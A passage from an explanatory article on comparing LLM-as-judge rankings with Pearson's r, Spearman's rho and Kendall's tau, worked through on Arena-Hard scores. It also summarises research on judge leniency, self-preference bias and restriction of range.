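We can count the reversed pairs by hand by listing the models in GPT-4's order and writing down Claude's ranks: 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 8, 7, 5, 6. Each reversed pair is a number with a smaller number somewhere to its right. The 9 has four smaller numbers to its right, the 8 has three, the 7 has two, and the others have none. So nine of the 36 pairs are reversed and 27 are in the same order, which gives *τ* = (27 − 9)/36 = 0.50.

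All nine reversed pairs are among the five models GPT-4 ranks lowest. Those five models form ten pairs, and the judges agree on only one, in which both rank Yi-34B above Starling-7B.

Tau is twice the share of pairs that both judges put in the same order, minus 1, so a tau of 0.50 means that the judges agree on 75% of pairs. This percentage is the easiest figure to use when choosing between two of these models. If the pair is picked at random, there is a one in four chance that the second judge would reverse the choice.

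### Why the three results differ

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010) explain in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* that one general formula covers all three coefficients. For each pair of models, the formula multiplies the gap between them under one judge by the gap under the other, then adds up these products and scales the sum to between −1 and 1. Measuring the gaps in points gives Pearson's r, and measuring them in ranks gives Spearman's rho. For Kendall's tau, every gap counts as 1 or −1, depending on which model is ahead.

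Three of the 36 pairs show how much this matters:

| Pair | Product of gaps in points | Product of gaps in ranks | Product of signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125-preview and Starling-7B | 55.0 × 31.3 = 1,721.5 | 8 × 5 = 40 | 1 |
| GPT-4-0613 and Yi-34B | 14.8 × (−16.0) = −236.8 | 3 × (−4) = −12 | −1 |
| Mixtral and Yi-34B | 0.3 × (−11.8) = −3.5 | 1 × (−2) = −2 | −1 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus rank GPT-4-0125-preview and Starling-7B in the same order, but they rank Mixtral and Yi-34B in opposite orders. The first pair has almost 500 times as much weight as the second in Pearson's r, while the two pairs cancel out in Kendall's tau. Each coefficient multiplies the gap between two models under one judge by their gap under the other. The nine pairs that the judges reverse, out of 36, make up 3% of the sum of the absolute products when gaps are measured in points (Pearson), 10% when they are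 measured in ranks (Spearman) and 25% when only their signs count (Kendall).

The judges also disagree about how far apart some models are. Both prefer Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-4-0613, but GPT-4 puts them 3.6 points and one rank apart, while Claude 3 Opus puts them 25.5 points and five ranks apart. Like reversed pairs, this mismatch lowers r and rho, but it does not affect tau.

Both the Pearson correlation of 0.85 and the Kendall correlation of 0.50 can mislead. Pearson's r is high largely because both judges score a few models far above the rest, and it hides their disagreement about the lower-ranked models. Kendall's tau gives full weight to differences that may mean nothing. GPT-4's scores for the last four models span only 1.8 points, so a slightly different set of prompts could have changed their order. Tau therefore probably overstates the judges' disagreement about differences that matter,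 though GPT-4-0613's fall from fifth to last does not come from a near-tie.

The Mixtral row shows that the coefficients can move in opposite directions. Suppose Claude's 34.8 does belong to Mixtral-8x22B, so that the correct GPT-4 score is 36.4 rather than 23.4. Then rho rises from 0.68 to 0.70 and tau from 0.50 to 0.56, because Mixtral moves ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo on GPT-4's list, as it already is on Claude's. But r falls from 0.85 to 0.81, because the scores now follow a straight line less closely.

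Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau both ignore the size of the gaps between scores, but they treat large moves in rank differently. If a second judge reverses the order within the top three, middle three and bottom three of nine models, nine pairs are reversed and tau is 0.50, the same as for GPT-4 and Claude. But no model moves more than two places, and rho is 0.80, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4 and Claude. If the second judge instead moves the top model to last place and keeps the others in order, only eight pairs are reversed and tau rises to 0.56. Rho falls to 0.40 because it uses squared rank differences, and the top model's drop of eight places contributes 64 of the total of 72 in Σ*d*².

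*Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a guide for practitioners, draws the same distinction, describing tau as more robust to outliers and rho as more sensitive to the size of rank differences. Both coefficients average zero when the two judges' scores are unrelated, so the guide's objection that they don't account for chance agreement doesn't hold for rankings. Its objection that a correlation is hard to translate into how a judge will perform in practice is sounder, though it applies least to tau, which converts into a share of pairs.

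### What leaves each coefficient unchanged

Adding the same number of points to all of one judge's scores changes none of the coefficients. If Claude gave every model 10 points more, its mean would also rise by 10, and every *y* − *ȳ* in Pearson's formula would stay the same. Multiplying all of a judge's scores by a positive number has no effect either, because the top and bottom of the formula change by the same factor. The coefficients can therefore compare a judge that scores from 1 to 10 with one that scores from 1 to 100, but they can't detect leniency, a judge's tendency to give all models higher scores. Claude's average here is 11.2 points above GPT-4's, and subtracting 11.2 from each of Claude's scores would make the averages equal without changing any of the three coefficients.

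Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau also survive any change that keeps the models in order, but Pearson's r does not. Converting both judges' Arena-Hard win rates into Bradley–Terry strengths, for example, gives:

| Scale of the scores | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Bradley–Terry strength | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Logarithm of the strength | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

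The judges' verdicts are the same in all three rows. On the strength scale, the best models are even further from the rest, and r rises. A researcher could get a higher correlation by choosing a different scale, so any report of r needs to include the scale of the scores.

Pearson's r equals 1 only if one judge's scores are an exact straight-line function of the other's, while Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau equal 1 whenever both judges rank the models in the same order.

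Xu, Hou and colleagues note that in large samples of normally distributed data, Pearson's r is at least as precise as any other estimate of the correlation. They recommend rho or tau when only ranks are available, when something has distorted the scale without changing the order, or when a small share of the data is extreme. A list of evaluated models with one or two far ahead of the others resembles the last case.

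### Ties and tau-b

Papers round their scores, which makes ties between models more common. If we round the Arena-Hard scores to whole numbers, GPT-4 gives 23 to Mixtral, Yi-34B and Starling-7B, and Claude gives 35 to GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral. Four pairs are then tied under one judge, so their order is neither the same under both judges nor reversed.

In 1945, Kendall published a treatment of ties that became the version known as tau-b. It is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing. The formula is

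*τ*_b = (*C* − *D*) / √[(*C* + *D* + *T*)(*C* + *D* + *U*)],

where *C* and *D* have the same meaning as before, *T* is the number of pairs tied only under GPT-4 and *U* is the number tied only under Claude. Pairs tied under both judges drop out. Without any ties, *T* and *U* are zero and tau-b equals the original tau, which statisticians now call tau-a.

With the rounded scores, *C* is 26, *D* is 6, *T* is 3 and *U* is 1. This gives *τ*_b = 20/√(35 × 33) = 0.59, compared with 0.50 before rounding. The increase comes from the rounding and doesn't mean the judges became more alike, because they had ranked three of the four pairs that turned into ties in opposite orders. Pearson's r stays at 0.85.

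The original formula would give 20/36, or 0.56, but it can't reach 1 when there are ties, even if the two judges give identical scores. Tau-b can reach 1, but it no longer converts exactly into a share of pairs. Converting 0.59 as if there were no ties would put 79% of pairs in the same order, while the real share is 72% of all pairs, or 81% of the pairs that neither judge ties. A paper with many ties should therefore give the pair counts as well as the coefficient.

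For Spearman's rho, tied models each get the average of the places they occupy. Mixtral, Yi-34B and Starling-7B, which would take places 7, 8 and 9 under GPT-4, all get rank 8. With ties, the formula using *d*² is only approximate, so it is safer to apply Pearson's formula to the ranks. This gives a rho of 0.73 for the rounded scores.

Ties are a bigger problem for answer-level correlations. A judge that scores 2,000 answers from 1 to 5 must give both answers the same score in at least about a fifth of all pairs, and in more if it uses some scores more often than others. When the two judges use scales of different lengths, tau-b may be unable to reach 1 even if the judges never contradict each other. SciPy also offers tau-c, which adjusts for the number of distinct scores.

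### Why a tau of 0.8 is not a rho of 0.8

For the same data, tau is usually the smallest of the three coefficients and r the largest, as *On Correlation Coefficients* (2024) points out. The nine Arena-Hard models follow this pattern. A tau from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a rho from another, and the pattern doesn't make r the best measure or tau the strictest.

If both judges' scores follow a bell curve, there is an exact conversion. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) gives the two formulas

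*ρ* = (6/π) arcsin(*r*/2) and *τ* = (2/π) arcsin(*r*),

where arcsin is the inverse of the sine function, in radians. To convert a tau of 0.8 into a rho, first solve the formula for tau to get *r* = sin(0.4π) = 0.951, then put this into the formula for rho to get 0.95. The same steps produce the last column of this table:

| Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Reversed pairs | Corresponding Spearman's rho |
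|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 30% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 10% | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% | 0.99 |

A Spearman's rho of 0.8 typically goes with a Kendall's tau of about 0.6, which means the two judges order one pair of models in five differently. At a tau of 0.8, they disagree on one pair in ten. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the judges would disagree on 38 pairs at a tau of 0.6 and 19 at a tau of 0.8.

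The conversion is only a guide, since real scores seldom follow a bell curve. *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho* (Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig, 2015) works out which combinations of tau and rho are possible. When the number of models is large, a tau of 0.8 can occur with any rho from 0.70 to 0.98, and a rho of 0.8 can occur with any tau from about 0.38 to 0.87. If a paper reports only a rho of 0.8, the share of reversed pairs could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 31%.

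Li and colleagues' results show what can get lost. They compared the rankings of 20 models on three benchmarks with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes, and reported both coefficients. The last column is calculated from tau, assuming no ties.

| Benchmark | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Reversed pairs out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.932 | 0.800 | 19 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 0.919 | 0.779 | 21 |
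| MT-Bench | 0.899 | 0.642 | 34 |

MT-Bench's rho is only 0.033 lower than Arena-Hard's, but MT-Bench has almost twice as many reversed pairs. Rho is so high for all three because 20 models of very different quality are hard to misplace by much, and small shifts in rank add little to Σ*d*².

For the nine models, whose tau is 0.50, the bell-curve formulas predict a rho of 0.69 and an r of 0.71. The actual rho of 0.68 is very close, but the actual Pearson's r of 0.85 is well above the prediction. It reflects both how much the judges agree and how the scores are spread out, with a long gap between GPT-4-0125-preview and the cluster at the bottom.

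## Why the rankings can agree when the judges favour different models

Replacing GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus as the Arena-Hard judge moved two of the nine models by more than 20 points, yet Pearson's r between the two sets of scores is 0.85. To see how both can be true, we can write the score a judge gives a model as a sum of four parts:

score = shared quality + leniency + model-specific preference + noise.

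Shared quality is whatever both judges reward in a model's answers. A judge's leniency adds the same amount to every model's score. Model-specific preference is how far the judge scores one model above or below what shared quality and leniency would give, and self-preference is one form of it. Noise is chance variation in single verdicts, such as when the judge happens to miss an error in one answer.

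In this invented example, the first judge gives model A 8 extra points. The second gives model B 8 extra points and also adds 10 points to every model's score.

| Model | Shared quality | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 78 | 80 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 25 | 25 | 35 |

Both judges rank the models A, B, C, D, so Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are both 1, and Pearson's r is 0.96. If B's shared quality were 65 instead of 55, the first judge would still put A ahead, by 78 to 65, but the second would put B ahead, by 83 to 80. Tau would fall to 0.67 and rho to 0.80, while r would stay at 0.96. The judges' preferences would be the same as before, but A and B would be close enough in quality for a preference of 8 points to reverse their order.

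### Leniency

Leniency changes none of the three coefficients, and *ComplexIF* gives an example. Three judges checked the same answers by 14 models to 1,471 tasks, and a model passed a task only if its answer met every requirement. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, and 61.2% with GPT-5.5.

Claude Opus 4.6 was 7.0 points more lenient than GPT-5.5 on average. Subtracting those 7.0 points from each model's difference between the two judges leaves between −2.7 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and +1.7, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is only 1.4 points for these remainders but about 8 points for the models' scores, so the two rankings are nearly identical.

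Leniency still matters when comparing scores from different judges. The 7.0-point gap is almost four times the average difference of 1.8 points, across the three judges, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### When a preference changes the order

A judge's preference changes the order of two models only if it is larger than the gap between them. More exactly, the lead of model A over model B under one judge is

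lead = quality gap + (preference for A − preference for B).

With GPT-5.5 as the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on *ComplexIF* by 3.6 points. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge raised Sonnet's score by 4.4 points more than Gemini's, which put Sonnet 0.8 points ahead. Most pairs of models were too far apart for such a shift to change their order, and the two judges ordered only three of the 91 pairs differently.

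The same idea gives a formula for the correlation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Let *V*q be the variance of shared quality across the models, and *V*a and *V*b the variances of the two judges' preferences. Leaving noise aside,

*r* = *V*q / √[(*V*q + *V*a)(*V*q + *V*b)].

The numerator contains only *V*q, because shared quality is the only part the two judges' scores have in common. The preferences appear in the denominator because they add to the variation in each judge's scores, and leniency appears in neither place.

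Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, so *V*q is 400. If each judge's preferences have a standard deviation of 5 points, *V*a and *V*b are both 25, and *r* = 400/425 = 0.94. The last column of this table assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of each judge's preferences | Pearson's r | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.94 | 11% |
| 10 points | 0.80 | 20% |
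| 20 points | 0.50 | 33% |

The judges can therefore have strong preferences even when r is 0.80. In the middle row, each judge moves about one model in three up or down by more than 10 points.

Most of the pairs that the judges order differently will be close in quality. With preferences of 10 points, the judges have a 46% chance of disagreeing on the order of two models that are 5 points apart in quality, but only a 3% chance if the models are 30 points apart. The two leading models are usually close, so the overall correlation is least informative for a reader choosing between them.

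The formula assumes that each judge's preferences are unrelated to the models' quality and to the other judge's preferences. Judges from two companies could easily break that assumption. If their preferences have a correlation of −0.5, so that each tends to favour the models the other marks down, r falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If the correlation is +0.5, so that they tend to favour the same models, r rises to 0.90 instead, although neither judge has become more accurate.

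### How averaging removes noise

Noise behaves differently from preference because it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If each model's score is the mean of *K* verdicts, and *V*n is the variance of the noise in one verdict, then without any preferences

*r* = *V*q / (*V*q + *V*n/*K*).

Suppose each verdict is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the models' long-run win rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then *V*q is 0.1², or 0.01. Verdicts that are wins half the time have a total variance of 0.25, which leaves 0.24 for the noise. With one verdict per model, *r* = 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, so the judges would seem to have almost nothing in common. More prompts change this quickly:

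| Prompts per model | Pearson's r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 0.95 |

The calculation assumes that noise is unrelated between judges and between prompts, which is not quite true. An error in an answer will often lower both judges' scores, so real answer-level correlations are usually far above 0.04. Averaging over 500 prompts also removes less noise if many of them are near-duplicates.

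Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove a judge's preferences, because a judge that favours a model does so on the new prompts too. If each judge in this example also has preferences with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, r is 0.77 with 500 prompts and 0.80 with 5,000, and adding more prompts can't raise it any further.

The judges in *ComplexIF* agreed only moderately on individual items, with a kappa between 0.53 and 0.64 for the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on roughly 440 items per model. Claude passed more tasks overall, so these disagreements didn't fully cancel out. But Claude was more lenient by a similar amount towards every model, which has little effect on the ranking.

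### The parts in the Arena-Hard scores

Noise is too small to explain why the Arena-Hard scores changed so much with the judge. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125's answers three times and got scores of 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75. The 95% confidence intervals, which reflect the limited number of prompts, reach about 2 to 3 points either side of most scores. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4-0613 lost 7.3 points, the three Claude models gained 11.4 to 16.8, and Yi-34B gained 23.5.

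Whether these changes reordered two models depends on how far apart the models started. Each row of this table starts with the model that GPT-4 ranked higher, and a negative number in the last column means that Claude ranked the two in the opposite order.

| Pair | Lead under GPT-4 | Change in lead | Lead under Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125-preview over Claude 3 Opus | 17.6 | −13.1 | 4.5 |
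| Claude 3 Opus over Claude 3 Sonnet | 13.6 | −5.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet over Claude 3 Haiku | 5.3 | +2.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4-0613 over GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 13.1 | −17.2 | −4.1 |
| GPT-4-0613 over Yi-34B | 14.8 | −30.8 | −16.0 |
| Mixtral over Yi-34B | 0.3 | −12.1 | −11.8 |

Claude 3 Opus gained 13.1 points on GPT-4-0125-preview but needed more than 17.6 to overtake it. The Claude models also kept their order because they all gained similar amounts. Of the nine reversed pairs, four involve GPT-4-0613. In the other five, GPT-4 had scored the two models less than 2 points apart, so even a weak preference could have reversed them.

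The average model gained 11.2 points under Claude. Subtracting this from each change leaves the difference between the two judges' preferences for that model, apart from noise:

| Evaluated model | Change under Claude | Change minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125-preview | −1.7 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4-0613 | −7.3 | −18.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | +9.9 | −1.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +11.4 | +0.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +16.8 | +5.6 |
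| Claude 3 Haiku | +14.6 | +3.4 |
| Mixtral | +11.4 | +0.2 |
| Yi-34B | +23.5 | +12.3 |
| Starling-7B | +22.0 | +10.8 |

Claude 3 Opus's gain of 11.4 points is almost exactly average, so it is poor evidence that the model favours itself. The Claude family gained only 3.1 points more than average, while the three open models gained 7.8 more than average and OpenAI's three gained 10.9 less. Mainly, OpenAI's models did better relative to the other models when GPT-4 was the judge than when Claude was. GPT-4 could be favouring them, Claude could be marking them down, or both. We can't tell which from two judges' scores, because we can only use them to measure the difference between the judges' preferences.

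The average gain of 11.2 points doesn't measure leniency alone either. A judge can't favour both answers in a comparison, so if GPT-4 prefers the fixed opponent, GPT-4-0314, it would give every other model a lower score and make Claude look lenient.

### Why Claude and GPT-4 gave different verdicts

Li and colleagues read examples on which the judges disagreed and found two main reasons. The first was that Claude gave milder verdicts. It seldom called one answer "significantly better" than another, and it sometimes missed small errors or treated them as minor. GPT-4 penalised them heavily, especially in coding and maths, where a small error can ruin the result.

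Mild verdicts should pull scores towards 50, because heavy wins and losses both count for less. This fits the open models and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which rose but stayed below 50, and GPT-4-0125-preview, which fell from 78.0 to 76.3. It doesn't easily explain why Claude 3 Opus rose from 60.4 to 71.8 or why GPT-4-0613 fell from 37.9 to 30.6, since both moved away from 50.

The second reason, which applied to a small subset of prompts, was that the judges used different criteria for a good answer. On a coding question, for example, Claude might choose a simple solution that teaches the user something and needs no external libraries, while GPT-4 might choose the most practical one. Li and colleagues considered both sets of criteria valid but thought GPT-4's were probably closer to the average user's.

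Answer length may also affect which models each judge favours. Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125 to explain things in as much detail as possible, which lengthened its average answer from 328 to 421 tokens (word pieces). Its score rose by 6.7 points under GPT-4 and by 12.8 under Claude. Telling it to be chatty also lengthened its answers, but its score rose by less than a point under either judge, so Claude seems to reward detail more than length. GPT-4-0613, which lost the most under Claude, wrote the shortest answers of the nine models, averaging 354 tokens, while Yi-34B, which gained the most, averaged 611. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4-0125-preview averaged 619 tokens and still did worse under Claude.

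The judges' "soft agreement" of 80% means that they were more than one step apart on the other 20% of verdicts. Either they picked opposite winners, or one gave a tie and the other a clear win. With 1,000 verdicts per model, that is about 200 such disagreements for each, many of which can cancel out in the score.

Soft agreement is a poor measure of whether a judge favours a particular model. If Claude had rated Yi-34B exactly one step higher than GPT-4 did on every prompt, soft agreement for that model would have been 100%, but its score from Claude would have been far higher. Small disagreements count as agreement whether they cancel out or all point the same way, but only those that all point the same way change a ranking.

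### Measuring preferences against human votes

Comparing judges with human judgements can show which judge favours a particular model. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges on answers from 63 models to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Ten language models, each prompted for a verdict in four different ways, made up 40 of the judges. The other eight were reward models, which are trained to output a single quality score. Gera and colleagues could compare the results for 59 of the 63 models with human votes from Chatbot Arena.

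They define a judge's bias towards a model as the model's win rate according to the judge minus its win rate according to people, averaged over its opponents. If people prefer a model to three opponents 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and a judge prefers it 60%, 65% and 85% of the time, the judge's bias towards it is +10 percentage points. This measures how much the judge favours a specific model, using human votes as a proxy for quality.

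Many judges also exaggerated the differences between models. When people preferred the stronger of two models about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness and measure it by fitting a curve with one parameter, *α*. An *α* of 1 means the judge's win rates match people's. If people give a model a win rate of 80%, a judge with an *α* of 2 gives it 90%, and a judge with an *α* of 3 gives it 94%. The judges' *α* values ranged from 0.6 to 5.5.

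Judges might be more decisive than humans because they use shortcuts to recognise strong models. The difference might also come from the human votes, since many voters with different tastes will produce less extreme win rates than one consistent judge. Gera and colleagues couldn't tell which. Either way, decisiveness widens the gaps between models without changing their order. It does make a judge seem biased towards every strong model and against every weak one, so the researchers corrected for it before measuring how much each judge's bias varied from model to model.

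The standard deviation of this corrected bias ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points. Judges with more variable bias tended to rank the models less accurately (*r* = −0.56), while more decisive judges tended to rank them more accurately (*r* = 0.55). The two traits were almost unrelated. When GPT-4o compared answers with a fixed opponent, as in Arena-Hard, its bias had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Its ranking still had a tau of 0.81 with the human one, so it put about 90% of pairs in the same order as people did. A judge can therefore have preferences of this size and still rank models well when the models are as varied as these.

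*JuStRank* also helps to interpret GPT-4-0613's poor result under Claude. People ranked this model 27th, but its median rank among the 48 judges was 38th. The evidence is indirect because neither GPT-4-1106-preview nor Claude 3 Opus was one of those judges, but it suggests that Claude's low score for GPT-4-0613 reflects a tendency common among language-model judges. If so, Claude and GPT-4 may differ on this model partly because GPT-4-1106-preview didn't share that tendency, or because a preference for OpenAI's models offset it.

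### How much of self-preference is bias

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Surface* that if GPT-4o, as a judge, prefers its own answers to those of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the preference could come from bias or from a real difference in quality. Their measure, the DBG score, is the share of comparisons that a judge's answers win according to the judge itself, minus the share they win according to neutral "gold" judges. If a judge prefers its own answers 70% of the time and the gold judges prefer them 60% of the time, the score is 10 points. *Beyond the Surface* treats any score above zero as self-preference.

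Another way to separate bias from quality is to use questions with known answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, general knowledge and coding, and looked at the cases in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong when another model is right.

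The 86% may not show strong bias, because a judge that solved a problem incorrectly may be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this with a control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* In cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. If the judge favoured the replacement just as often, the original result was no evidence of self-preference.

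They applied this control to the experiments of four earlier papers, including both by Chen and colleagues. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. GPT-4's self-preference disappeared. When it compared its own inferior summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles with better ones, it gave its own an average 49% chance of being better, 18 percentage points lower than the chance it gave other models' inferior summaries. This result rests on only 59 cases, and another language model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior.

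Some self-preference remained after the control. On general-knowledge questions that Qwen2.5-72B had answered incorrectly, it assigned its own answer a probability of 62%, 19 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues accept that self-preference exists but argue that earlier measurements greatly overstated it and often singled out the wrong models. The control is imperfect because two answers can both lose to the same reference without being equally bad, but stricter ways of matching the answers gave similar results.

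Newer judges also show some self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models to judge whether code written by each of them would pass a series of tests. The correct answers came from running the code. On tests that the code failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark its own code as passing as code from unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely. GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly, so its ratio comes from relatively few errors.

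A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and was zero in the easiest group. Unlike Roytburg and colleagues, they didn't match individual answers, but their results suggest that difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

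Other comparisons found little or no consistent self-preference. In *JuStRank*, Llama 3 70B favoured itself by 9 to 15 percentage points under three of the four ways of asking for a verdict, while GPT-4o-mini showed no significant self-preference under any of them. In *ComplexIF*, GPT-OSS 120B gave itself 2.8 points more than the average of the other two judges, but it also gave two unrelated Qwen models even more, 3.0 and 3.9 points above that average, and marked Claude Opus 4.6 down by 3.4. The paper concludes that GPT-OSS 120B pushes all scores towards the middle, which helps weak models, including itself.

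Pombal and colleagues also measured how far self-preference could shift a leaderboard, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. They compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of five judges, then subtracted the judge's average leniency. These are the points that remained for two models:

| Judge | Extra points for GPT-5 | Extra points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
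| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.9 | +1.5 |

GPT-5 favoured itself most, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave GPT-5 slightly more extra points than it gave itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the five judges behind the majority verdict, which may hide some of its preferences. Taken at face value, GPT-5's verdicts add 2.6 points to GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude's verdicts add 0.4. Despite GPT-5's self-preference, the two judges would therefore agree on which model is better unless the majority verdict put Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead by between 0.4 and 2.6 points.

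## How far the coefficient depends on the models compared and on chance

The coefficients for the nine Arena-Hard models blend two very different results, since GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus agree on the order of the top four but on only one of the ten pairs among the other five. This table recalculates the coefficients on parts of the list:

| Models included | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
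| All nine | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Without GPT-4-0125-preview | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Without GPT-4-0613 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Top four only | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bottom five only | −0.67 | −0.90 | −0.80 |

Every row uses the same verdicts. Dropping the model that both judges rank first lowers tau from 0.50 to 0.36, and dropping a different model raises it to 0.64.

The bottom row probably overstates the disagreement, because the split falls exactly where the judges begin to differ. If Claude had ranked those five models at random, rho would be −0.9 or lower in 5 of the 120 possible orders, or 4%. The chance of finding a group like this somewhere in a list of nine models is higher.

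### How a wide range of quality raises the coefficient

Of the 36 pairs of models, 20 combine a model from the top four with one from the bottom five, and the judges agree on all 20. Even if they disagreed on the other 16, rho would still be 0.50 and tau would be 0.11.

The formula that splits scores into shared quality and preferences shows the same effect. Suppose each judge's preferences have a standard deviation of 10 points, and only the choice of models changes:

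| Standard deviation of the models' quality | Pearson's r | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 0.94 | 11% |
| 20 points | 0.80 | 20% |
| 10 points | 0.50 | 33% |
| 5 points | 0.20 | 44% |

Statisticians call the drop in the coefficient from the top of this table to the bottom "restriction of range". A researcher can raise the coefficient again by adding a few old, weak models to the list, without making the judges any more alike.

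In machine translation, one or two outlying systems have changed correlations drastically. The field's annual conference tests automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, by correlating their scores with human ones. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the 2019 results. For 22 English–German systems, a metric called YiSi-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human scores, but removing two outliers reduced it to −0.01. The same change reduced the correlation for BLEU, the field's standard metric, from 0.97 to 0.81. An outlier can also lower the coefficient. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor English–Russian system, and its correlation was −0.77 with that system and 0.13 without it.

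To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues divide each system's distance from the median human score by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They discard any system whose result exceeds 2.5. When the same rule is applied to the scores GPT-4 gave as judge on Arena-Hard, GPT-4-0125-preview gets 1.9, so it would stay.

They apply this test only to the human scores, because a metric's misplacing a system is evidence about the metric. The same caution applies to judges: removing GPT-4-0613 because it fits the line badly would raise r to 0.94, but it would also remove the clearest disagreement between the two judges.

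### Close models and noise

The four models that GPT-4 scored within 1.8 points of each other all have overlapping 95% intervals. If the errors in the scores are independent, a new set of 500 prompts would have roughly a 44% chance of reversing the order of Mixtral and Yi-34B, which are 0.3 points apart. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and Starling-7B, at the two ends of the group, the chance would be about 19%.

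The five reversed pairs within this group are therefore weak evidence that the judges contradict each other. The judges still differ in some way, because Claude scored Yi-34B and Starling-7B at least 10 points above the other two models. Noise can't explain the other four reversed pairs, which all involve GPT-4-0613.

A researcher can measure the effect of noise alone by ranking the models twice with the same judge, once on each half of the prompts. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables, does this with datasets in place of prompts. It also notes that two rankings from separate limited samples differ from each other more than either differs from the ranking that unlimited data would produce, about twice as much when the samples are large, so a perfect tau should not be expected. Two judges that score the same answers share some of their noise, which makes this factor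 smaller, but the pairs of models they order differently still include errors from both rankings.

Researchers can also calculate a correlation only on pairs with close scores, since most disagreements occur there. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, did this for ROUGE, a metric that scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one. New summarisation systems typically improved on older ones by about 0.5 ROUGE points. For pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, tau was close to zero, so ROUGE was almost useless for predicting which of the two people would prefer.

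Among the nine Arena-Hard models, GPT-4 scores seven pairs less than 5 points apart, and Claude ranks only two of them in the same order. Claude ranks 25 of the other 29 pairs in the same order as GPT-4. Tau is therefore −0.43 for the close pairs and 0.72 for the rest.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, found this pattern when they correlated more than 40 benchmarks, rather than judges, with one another. Correlations were lower for models next to each other in the ranking than for the same number of models picked at random, and the gap was widest for small groups. Two benchmarks could agree well over a broad list but poorly on the top five. They recommend using at least ten models, picked at random from the whole range, and reporting separate figures for groups of neighbouring models.

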